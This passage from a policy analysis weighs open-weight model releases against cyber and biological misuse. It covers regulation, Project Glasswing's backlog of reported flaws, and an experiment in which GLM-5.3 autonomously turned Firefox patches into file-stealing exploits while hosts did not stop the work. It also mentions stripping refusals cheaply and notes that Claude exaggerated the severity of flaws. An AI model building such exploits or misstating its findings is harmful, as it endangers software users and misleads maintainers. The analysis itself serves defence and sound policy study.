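| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Yes | Yes, in public services | Yes, if they serve the public in China |
| China's draft export list | Not yet final | Exempts technology that is already public | No, it covers exports from China |

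The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It exempts open-source models from the first two duties if the developer publishes the weights and basic information about the model's design and use, and if the licence lets people use, change and share the model freely. GLM-5.3's licence may not qualify because of its condition for large hosting companies.

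The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk". Their developers must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether it is open or closed. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common approximation for training compute is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. A model that uses 40 billion parameters per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about 7.2 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is below the threshold. Large open models often use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, so a model could be very good at hacking without triggering the presumption. The European Commission can still designate such a model on the basis of its capabilities, but somebody has to measure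 those first.

People who modify models face few of these duties. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The Act also largely exempts free and open-source AI systems unless they fall into its high-risk or other specially regulated categories, so volunteers can release many agent frameworks without any duty to test them.

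Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers that do business in Europe therefore bear a larger share of the harm their models cause. But the Commission can't recall weights that have been released. Its powers also began too late to explain why OpenAI tested gpt-oss in 2025 or why no tests were published for GLM-5.2 in June 2026.

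### US vetting and the White House accord

The US government's framework for vetting advanced models leaves out open ones. It follows an executive order of 2 June 2026 and lets developers give the government a model up to 30 days before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) adds that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" has a clear definition. The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

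People familiar with the White House plan to vet AI models say it focuses on leading US developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering open models from US companies. Under both descriptions, Z.ai and Moonshot are outside the review. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies in August they were considering adding open models to the review.

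The exemption gets the risks backwards, because developers can still withdraw the models that get reviewed but not the ones that are exempt. A US developer could even avoid a month's review by publishing a model's weights, though this might not work in practice. Gao cites Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, who says that companies have no real room to refuse once the White House considers a model a national security risk.

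The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is broader but also voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their frontier models for dangers such as cyber and biological misuse, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor to check them too, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

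Mascellino mentions no exemption for open models, so the accord could apply if a signatory published a frontier one. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mistral and the main Chinese developers didn't sign. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest cloud companies, were at the White House lunch but didn't sign either.

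The signatories have since agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. But they set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The accord has no penalties, though President Trump called it "morally binding". It may still influence companies through their reputations, because outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor. The accord's text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

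### China's rules

Chinese developers face compulsory rules, but Graham Webster of Stanford, cited by The Next Web, notes that these target political content and social stability more than catastrophic cyber or biological misuse. China's 2023 Interim Measures make companies that offer generative AI to the public responsible for content, privacy, labelling and handling incidents. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people also need a security assessment and must register their algorithms. Commey notes that the rules don't cover research or internal use.

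These rules give Z.ai a strong reason to control what its public chatbot says about politics, and much less reason to test whether a downloaded model writes exploits. They may partly explain why Chinese developers publish so little about dangerous capabilities. But the rules don't forbid testing for those capabilities, and Z.ai changed its practice for GLM-5.3 while the same rules applied.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent misuse. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for other open-source exports. GLM-5.3's published weights should therefore be exempt. The draft could matter more for future models if officials decide that publishing new weights counts as an export, because they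 could then examine a model before its release. The US framework lacks such a check. It is unclear whether Chinese officials would look for hacking skills or mainly protect China's technological lead.

### Developers who think openness is safer

Some developers see open weights as a safety measure. One reason, which Özcan and colleagues describe, is that thousands of outsiders may find problems that a company's own testers miss. Another is that defenders need models they control. After commercial models refused to help investigate its breach, Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions, which also kept the evidence private. According to The Next Web, Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, believes the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more.

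Supporters of open models also worry about a few closed-model companies controlling AI. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter that Microsoft (2026) also posted, compares open models to open-source software, which the US military and federal agencies use for cybersecurity and other critical work. Gao reports that Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia argue that open models increase competition and strengthen defence.

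The comparison with software is weaker for repairs, because a fix for an open-source program protects the users who install it, but a safer version of an open model doesn't stop attackers from using the old one. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI also thinks Delangue overstates the benefit to defenders, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

People on both sides of the open-weights debate may be sincere, but their beliefs often match their business interests. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Anthropic earns money from access to models that nobody else can run. The Next Web notes that Anthropic's main concern about open weights used to be theft of its intellectual property and is now safety. The change could reflect how much more capable open models have become, or safety could be a more persuasive argument for the same position.

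A developer that believes in openness should still test its models before release. If it trusts outside scrutiny, it should want to publish the results so that outsiders can check them and look for what it missed. Even Hugging Face, after commercial models refused its requests, recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted private model ready for emergencies.

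## How much time defenders have and what attackers have done

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. On 28 August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which nearly matched it at writing exploits. Defenders therefore had just under five months to prepare before anyone could use that skill without its developer's safeguards. By the end of that period, the maintainers of open-source software had fixed about 420 of the flaws that Anthropic's models had found. Thousands more possible flaws had not yet been checked.

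Attackers have used AI agents much more since September, mostly against old and familiar weaknesses. Only some of the evidence points to open models.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner calls the delay between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its spread to cheaper ones an "adaptation buffer". Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues against trying to keep dangerous models out of circulation permanently. Governments can keep track of the most advanced models because few companies can afford to train them. But a model that could help a novice attack a power grid stays just as dangerous as it gets cheaper, and within a couple of years it may run on a gaming computer. A government that still wanted to restrict it would have to monitor a growing number of people and would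 become less effective at doing so. Toner concludes that governments should use the delay to prepare instead.

Toner's buffer begins when people can clearly foresee a capability, which may be before any model has it. Defenders can therefore gain time if companies delay its spread, for example by keeping new models private for a while, or if researchers get better at predicting what the next models will do.

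The buffer may also prove too short. Toner notes that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. A better agent framework could do this, and defenders would have no release date to prepare for.

Toner thinks defenders who use the newest models will be safe from attackers with older ones only in some cases, not always, as some people argue. The newest model can find a flaw in a hospital's software, but the hospital is still vulnerable until it installs the fix.

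After someone finds a flaw, somebody has to confirm that it is real and tell the software's maintainers. The maintainers have to write a fix, test it and release a new version, and then all users have to install it. AI has made finding flaws much faster, but finding one a month sooner doesn't help if the report then waits a month in a queue.

### What Project Glasswing fixed

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview and other Claude models to search open-source software for flaws, and it publishes the results of this search on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a "candidate" as any crash or suspected flaw that Claude has recorded, before anyone has checked it.

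The table shows how the totals grew. The May figures come from Openwall (2026), a security mailing list that quoted the dashboard, and from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The September figures come from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

| Date | Candidates | Reported to maintainers | Known to have a fix |
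|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| Early September | 26,153 | About 2,600 | 421 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

The number of reported flaws without a known fix roughly tripled, from 1,499 in May to 4,458 in November. Maintainers kept fixing about three flaws a day from late May until November. At that pace, fixing all 4,458 would take around four years. Some will turn out to be duplicates, false alarms or too minor to fix, so the real backlog is smaller, but nobody knows by how much.

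Many flaws have not yet reached maintainers. By November, six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidate flaws for Anthropic and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 findings had gone to maintainers by this route. Anthropic says many bugs it knows to be real are still unreported because it and its partners lack the capacity to report them.

### Why the counts of fixes differ

VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger on 2 November, when the dashboard showed 629. VulnCheck's count had risen by just 15 since September, and the company called the result "a staggering failure".

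Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the two numbers measure different things. The 629 are all the reported flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to the report. The 217 are only the entries that the ledger marks as fixed. VulnCheck also compares the 217 with all 37,966 candidates, most of which nobody has checked. It is fairer to count only the flaws that maintainers have heard about. They had fixed 6% of these in May and 12% in November, which left seven out of eight without a known fix.

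VulnCheck's criticism of the quality of the reports is better supported. Anthropic says that 94.2% of the findings its outside firms reviewed were real, but the firms reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates, and the figure includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Claude also tends to exaggerate severity. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

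In May, Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data, spent hours checking five findings that Anthropic had described as confirmed, and found one low-severity flaw among them. By November, Anthropic had sent curl 45 reports, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Of the 34 that had become public, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were low-severity flaws, and nine were awaiting assessment.

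In trying to go faster, Anthropic has moved some of the checking to maintainers. In October, it said it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. The November dashboard counts only 3,225 direct reports, because Anthropic had withdrawn some and found that many others duplicated its own findings.

curl has responded to the flood of reports from all sources by asking people to post flaws of low and medium severity publicly. This saves its maintainers work, but it also lets attackers read about those flaws before a fix exists.

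Better checking seems to help. Cornelißen's own site runs a small AI search for flaws that verifies each finding before contacting anyone and supplies evidence. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Cornelißen has an interest in presenting the search well, and nobody has shown that the same care is possible for 38,000 candidates.

### How much the head start was worth

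The public figures leave out the flaws that Glasswing's partners find and fix in their own products. Anthropic reported in May that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These fixes may matter more than the open-source ones, but outsiders can't count them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) complained in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. Anthropic has since published more about the open-source flaws, but not about its partners' work.

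A released fix also has to be installed on people's machines. Research by the financial company Moody's found that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October. If the flaws found by Claude take as long, a fix had to be released by late May to reach a typical organisation before GLM-5.3's weights appeared. As of 22 May, Anthropic knew of 97 released fixes for these flaws.

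VulnCheck knows of real attacks exploiting only two of the 442 publicly recorded flaws it credits Anthropic with finding. Its researcher Patrick Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number could also be low because the flaws were fixed before attackers exploited them, which is why defenders look for flaws.

Fasano and colleagues describe Glasswing as a head start that ended when GLM-5.3 arrived. It was probably valuable for the companies that took part. It also produced a very long list of problems in open-source software, but only a few hundred fixes.

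### Turning Firefox's fixes into attacks

Each published fix also opens a patch gap, the period before people install the fix, when attackers can still exploit the flaw. Attackers used to need a rare specialist to work backwards from a fix to an exploit. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could do this alone for 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. The model also built complete attacks from 8 of 21 patches to the core of Windows, although Microsoft doesn't publish the source code.

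In October, Epoch AI tested whether someone could do this with an open model. Firefox was a natural target because its developer, Mozilla, publishes the browser's source code, including security fixes, before it ships the next version. Mozilla describes these fixes as ordinary improvements to avoid attracting attention.

Ament and colleagues wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. They gave GLM-5.3 the current version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the information public on the day that version was released. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that they told the model to look for fixes users had not yet received, then gave it no further help. The model had up to 48 hours for each attempt.

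The goal was a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything. The attacker could use it to steal saved passwords or the data that keeps a person logged in to a website.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions current between 17 September and 26 October. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and attacking each version cost about $1,000 at hosting companies' prices. The model worked out by itself which changes were security fixes and which flaws to exploit. When Firefox's other protections stopped one attack from reading the file, the model diagnosed the problem, dropped the approaches that failed and added stages until the attack worked.

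To attack the most recent versions, GLM-5.3 needed an undisclosed flaw as well as the published fixes, and it found the same flaw in every attempt. Ament and colleagues reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. The researchers expect the fix to make similar attacks considerably harder, but they don't know whether it prevents them.

The same approach failed against Google Chrome, even after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues warn that this is weak evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open model might have succeeded. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of such a model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November.

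None of the companies that hosted GLM-5.3 for these tests stopped the work, and neither did Z.ai on its own service. The researchers described the task as a security exercise, which an attacker could also do, and otherwise behaved exactly as an attacker would.

### What the experiment says about real attacks

The $1,000 is the cost of one more attack once the preparation is done. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic environment without internet access, and an attacker would have to do some of this preparation too. After that, keeping the attack up to date through six versions in 40 days would cost $6,000, or around $55,000 a year at that rate. Most lone hackers couldn't afford that, but a criminal group or a government could.

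The six successes are also not fully independent. The Firefox versions came out within weeks of each other and share most of their code, and several of the attacks relied on the same unpublished flaw. The successes are strong evidence that GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox during those weeks, but weaker evidence that it could attack other programs, since it failed against Chrome.

An exploit is only one part of a crime. Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the attacker also has to set up a website and get people to visit it. The attacker then has to use the stolen files before the victim notices. The experiment didn't test any of this, and it didn't show that real attackers were doing the same thing.

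Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. An attacker who needs 12 to 48 hours to build an exploit would have several days to use it before most people received the fix. Routers and phones are exposed for longer, because their updates often take weeks or months.

Some attackers already move quickly. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes an experiment with decoy copies of OpenEMR, free software that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use for patient records. VulnCheck published a large batch of flaws in OpenEMR on 8 November and put vulnerable decoys online in seven countries. The first attacks arrived the next day, and over 23 days the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from 12 internet addresses. This is direct evidence that defenders may have only hours to respond. The experiment doesn't show whether the attackers used AI, because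 some of the flaws were of common kinds that people can exploit by hand.

Ament and colleagues advise software projects to keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, release them sooner after writing them, and avoid publishing fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws. Keeping fixes private is hard for open-source projects, where volunteers review each other's changes in public. Closed source code also gives less protection than it used to, as Anthropic's results with Windows show. Ament and colleagues don't say whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall.

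### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

It is hard to prove that an attacker used AI, and harder to prove which model, because the victim usually sees only what arrives at its servers. An attack that makes hundreds of attempts without a pause, or leaves traces of a known framework, probably came from an agent. But most frameworks can use many models, so these signs don't show which one was used. Misuse of open models is also likely to be underreported compared with misuse of closed ones, because private copies leave no account records.

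The best evidence comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which on 24 November reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents in which attackers used agent frameworks built for security testing. Some of the attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attackers a foothold inside a network (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*).

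The NCSC says Artex is the framework attracting the most attention, and it names five others. Attackers reportedly used Artex to compromise the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

This is good evidence that attackers used AI, though the NCSC gave no figure for the rise. The evidence that they used open models is weaker. The NCSC attributes the low cost of the attacks largely to frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorised access to AI companies' services, so some of the attacks may have run on closed models, and the NCSC did not say how many. The rise began just after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, but the timing alone doesn't show that GLM-5.3 caused it.

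The attacks don't seem to have needed a model as good as GLM-5.3 either. The NCSC says none of the weaknesses were new and the agents used tools available to any typical attacker. The frameworks were faster, more thorough and cheaper than a person, and they learned from failures immediately. They were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, though later ones may be stealthier. Standard security practice could have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen.

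If that is right, the defender window for Mythos-level exploits has little to do with the attacks seen so far. Weaker models could already look for forgotten passwords and unprotected servers. Frameworks have probably since become good enough, and models cheap enough, to run that search on a very large number of organisations.

On 5 December, the FBI gave a broader warning that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026). The warning is reasonable evidence that the attackers used AI, but such campaigns can use closed models as easily as open ones.

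Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is roughly eight times as many per day. Many of the breaches are suspected to involve AI, but this is not confirmed, and the figures don't distinguish between open and closed models. The number of reports can also overstate the number of attacks, because one breach at a supplier can lead many of its customers to file their own reports.

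"Black October" began as a name for a run of critical vulnerability disclosures in the second half of that month. They included a flaw called PHP2Shell and another in GitLab, a platform where companies store their code. Lambert writes that people saw Black October as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialise. Specialists who help organisations respond to cyberattacks were under strain, and at the end of the month the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars.

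These events are the weakest evidence about open models. A disclosure means that someone, often a defender, found a flaw. Lambert notes that cryptocurrency companies have a long history of hacks, so we can learn little about AI from the Binance incident.

| Event | Did attackers use AI? | Did they use an open model? |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in attacks reported by the NCSC | Yes | In some cases, but the share is unknown |
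| Campaigns against critical infrastructure | Yes, according to the FBI | Not established |
| Breach reports in Japan | Suspected in many cases | Not established |
| Black October disclosures | Not established | Not established |
| Attacks on OpenEMR decoys | Not established | Not established |

### The share of flaws that attackers exploit

Another way to look for an effect is to track the share of known software vulnerabilities that attackers exploit, which has stayed near 1.4% even as the number of vulnerabilities has grown. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

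A steady share is less reassuring when the number of known flaws has roughly doubled, because the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled too. If attackers exploit 1.4% of 100,000 flaws, they exploit about 1,400, whereas the same share of the previous year's total would be fewer than 700.

Still, the figure counts against the most alarming predictions, because the share should have risen if AI had made almost anything easy to exploit. So far, AI seems to have increased discovery at least as much as exploitation. On 3 November, the NCSC's annual review similarly described a surge in vulnerabilities but reported that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

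Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. The two statements are compatible because the attacks the agency described in November used old weaknesses. A break-in that uses a forgotten key doesn't exploit a newly recorded flaw, so it isn't counted in the 1.4%.

The share also misses exploitation that nobody has noticed or listed. When VulnCheck published its OpenEMR results in December, attackers had exploited eight flaws in OpenEMR, none of which were in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The share for 2026 may still rise because attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws.

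### Would an open Mythos have been fine?

A few weeks before Black October, Lambert claimed that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos Preview in April. He thought the release would have led to more security incidents by accelerating existing trends, but would not have caused a sudden jump in risk.

Lambert starts from the warnings people gave in April. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on the world's biggest problems, said it would be "an actual disaster" if the model fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic wrote that the spread of such capabilities could have severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security. Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level people feared. More than a month after Z.ai published its weights, there was little public evidence that much had changed,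 and the predictions implied by fears of open models looked likely to be wrong.

The argument has three weak points. First, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits but did less well on long, complete attacks, and it was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's broader cyber index. Second, a month is a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool. Third, the NCSC later reported a marked rise.

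Few attacks in September might mean that the head start worked, rather than that defenders never needed it. GLM-5.3 arrived after nearly five months of repairs, while attackers using Mythos Preview in April would have faced software without those repairs.

The strength of this argument depends on how much Glasswing achieved. If maintainers and companies had fixed most of the dangerous flaws by August, GLM-5.3's quiet first month is little evidence of what would have followed an open release in April. If they had fixed few of them, attackers with GLM-5.3 had almost the same opportunities as attackers with Mythos Preview would have had, and Lambert's comparison is good. Critics of Glasswing who also fear open models can't easily say both that the project fixed almost nothing and that it prevented a disaster. The public figures for open-source software support Lambert. The partners' private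 fixes could outweigh them, but nobody outside those companies can tell.

On 30 October, after the disclosures and Epoch AI's Firefox results, Lambert still largely stood by this view, but he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He now expected that the software industry would have to change how it works, at considerable expense and with a period of turbulence. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted instability but not collapse. He distinguished between technology companies having to work very hard to keep people secure and public infrastructure failing.

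By that standard, the attacks since then fit Lambert's view better than Wiblin's. They have been numerous and costly, but most exploited weaknesses that organisations could have fixed years ago. They have still been worse than Lambert's original claim suggested.

Lambert also thinks that open models provide balance between attackers and defenders. This has some support, since Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 when it had to defend itself and closed models wouldn't help. But David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automatic defences aren't yet mature enough for people to rely on. A hospital can't accept a defensive agent that even occasionally shuts down the wrong system, whereas an attacker can use an agent that fails nine times in ten.

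On 1 December, the NCSC said that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest hacking test, in which nobody had planted a flaw. It called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to expose less of their software to the internet and to install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). If open models keep trailing the frontier by four to seven months, as they have recently, anyone will be able to download a model this capable by the spring or summer of 2027. Maintainers would begin the months before that release with thousands of reports left over from the previous such period.

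### Biology

Nobody has reported a biological attack like the cyberattacks of the autumn, so the best evidence comes from an experiment. In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). One group could use AI models, and the other had only the internet. Both groups attempted a series of tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus.

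AI made no significant difference to how many people completed the core set of tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

With so few successes, the trial could detect only a very large effect. Even if AI had doubled the chance of finishing, from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would have found no significant difference more than two times in three. The result therefore shows that mid-2025 models didn't let most novices do this work, but they could still have had a smaller effect that would matter if many people tried.

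Results on the individual tasks hint at such an effect. The AI group did better on four of the five, with the largest difference in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty range is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made success somewhat less likely or much more likely. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they didn't finish.

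The trial is still more informative than a written test. In early 2025, OpenAI said several of its biology evaluations showed its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Hong and colleagues found that strong results on such tests did not translate into a clear advantage in the laboratory. A novice who gets good advice can still contaminate a sample or misjudge what healthy cells look like.

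The trial's main limit is that participants used models from mid-2025, and closed models have improved a great deal since then. Open models have probably caught up with the ones in the trial, because OpenAI's hostile fine-tuning had already brought its open model gpt-oss roughly level with o3 on several biology tests in August 2025. The trial is therefore a fair guide to what novices could get from an open model around the end of 2025. Nobody has published a comparable trial with a model like GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. The trial also tested only novices, and a trained biologist with one difficult problem might benefit more, or hardly at all.

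A defender window in biology would also have to be much longer, because vaccines take months or years to develop, test and manufacture, while a browser company can send a fix to most of its users within days. Toner's suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines and drugs that work against many viruses, storing protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. None of these depends on knowing which model an attacker will use, so governments can start before anyone has shown that a model gives novices significant help. Toner argued in 2025 that the buffer for known pathogens had already begun, and the trial suggests that it had not yet ended that summer.

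## When releasing a model does more harm than good

Publishing a model's weights is most harmful when it gives a dangerous ability to attackers who had no other way to get it, and defenders can't respond in time. It does the most good when attackers already have something similar and defenders don't. Both situations occur in hacking. The case for caution is stronger in biology because defence is so slow, although nobody has yet shown that today's open models give novices much help.

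### What a release adds

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose six steps for assessing it:

1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
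4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

An open model may, for example, give accurate information about a dangerous pathogen, but this adds little risk if anyone can find the same information on the web. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six left some of this analysis incomplete. The studies could still have been right about the danger, but they hadn't shown that open models increased it.

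Kapoor and colleagues then assessed two threats themselves. They rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws as low because attackers already had good tools for this, defenders could use open models too, and no attacker was known to have succeeded with one. They rated the risk from fake sexual images as considerable because open models let people with no expertise make images of a specific person, and plausible defences were weak.

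The low rating for hacking was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions are weaker now, because attackers have since used agent frameworks with cheap open models, and some defenders have found that the best closed models refuse to help them. The six steps are still useful, but the 2024 rating is out of date.

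Whether a release does more harm than good also depends on which models it is compared with. GLM-5.3 was much better at writing exploits than earlier open models. It added less capability beyond closed models that anyone could pay to use, but it removed the chance that a provider would refuse a request or close an account. That loss matters more when providers' safeguards work well. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, since people can get past its safeguards too.

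Marginal risk alone isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't compare the risk with the benefits of release or include what people lose if a developer withholds a model. It also can't account for dangers nobody has thought of.

### How small steps add up

Each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next one. If every release raises the risk from open models by 5%, each developer can truthfully say that its own model adds little, but after ten releases the risk has risen by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). At one release every two months, this would take less than two years.

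Developers can also use each other as an excuse. If two companies are about to publish similar models, each can correctly say that its own release makes no difference, but only because the other is going ahead too.

Marginal risk is therefore more useful to a single developer deciding whether to release a model than to a government writing a rule for every developer. The developer can't do much about the total risk if its competitors keep publishing, so it makes sense to ask what its own release would add. The government can affect the whole series of releases, so it should compare today's open models with those of a year or two ago.

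That comparison also has to include defences. If better defences cut the risk by 5% each time a new model raised it by 5%, the total risk would hardly change. The danger comes from a long run of small increases that defenders don't match.

### Who withholding delays

Commey built a mathematical model of the decision to publish. It compares four policies for a developer that already has a model useful for both attack and defence:

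- Controlled access: people use the model through the developer's service or another restricted channel.
- A defender-first window: selected defenders get the model early, and the developer publishes the weights later.
- Safeguarded open weights: the developer publishes the weights immediately, with refusals and other removable safeguards.
- Minimally restricted open weights: the developer publishes them immediately with few safeguards.

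Release policies affect three groups. If a developer withholds a model, capable attackers, such as states and organised criminals, could steal it, distil it, buy access through a middleman or wait for another company to publish something similar. Casual attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders range from large companies to volunteers who maintain a single program, and many can't use the routes open to capable attackers.

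Nobody knows exactly when a group will find an adequate substitute, so Commey treats the time as random. A rate λ describes how quickly a group tends to find one, and the average time is 1/λ. Rates for separate routes add together. If stealing a model would take two years on average and distilling it would take one, the rates are 0.5 and 1 a year, so a group pursuing both would succeed after eight months on average.

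Now suppose the developer withholds the model for a year. Some capable attackers will find a substitute during that time, and from then on the restriction no longer holds them back. Only people who still have no substitute would gain the ability from a release. Their share after *t* years is:

Share still without a substitute = e^(−λt)

The table uses Commey's baseline rates for capable attackers and defenders, and assumes that casual attackers have no other route.

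| Group | Average time to a substitute | Have one after a year | Still without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable attackers | 1.05 years | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 50% |
| Casual attackers | No other route | 0% | 100% |

In this example, withholding the model hinders more defenders than capable attackers. The best reason to withhold it is that this also hinders all the casual attackers.

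The rates are illustrative, and other values can reverse the result. If capable attackers needed five years on average to obtain a substitute and defenders only eight months, a release would add 3.7 times as much ability to attackers as to defenders after one year. Even if attackers had better substitutes than defenders, they could gain more from a release if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

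In the extreme case, a state already has an equally good model. Withholding another one doesn't reduce what that state can do, but it may leave its targets without a useful tool. The developer then needs a different reason to withhold the model, such as preventing casual misuse or some lasting harm.

### Whether defenders can finish first

A defender-first window creates a real head start only if defenders have protection in place before capable attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Commey gives the chance of this as:

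P(defenders finish first) = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which the selected defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which capable attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the window in years. The fraction μ/(μ + λ) is the chance that defenders would finish first if there were no deadline. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

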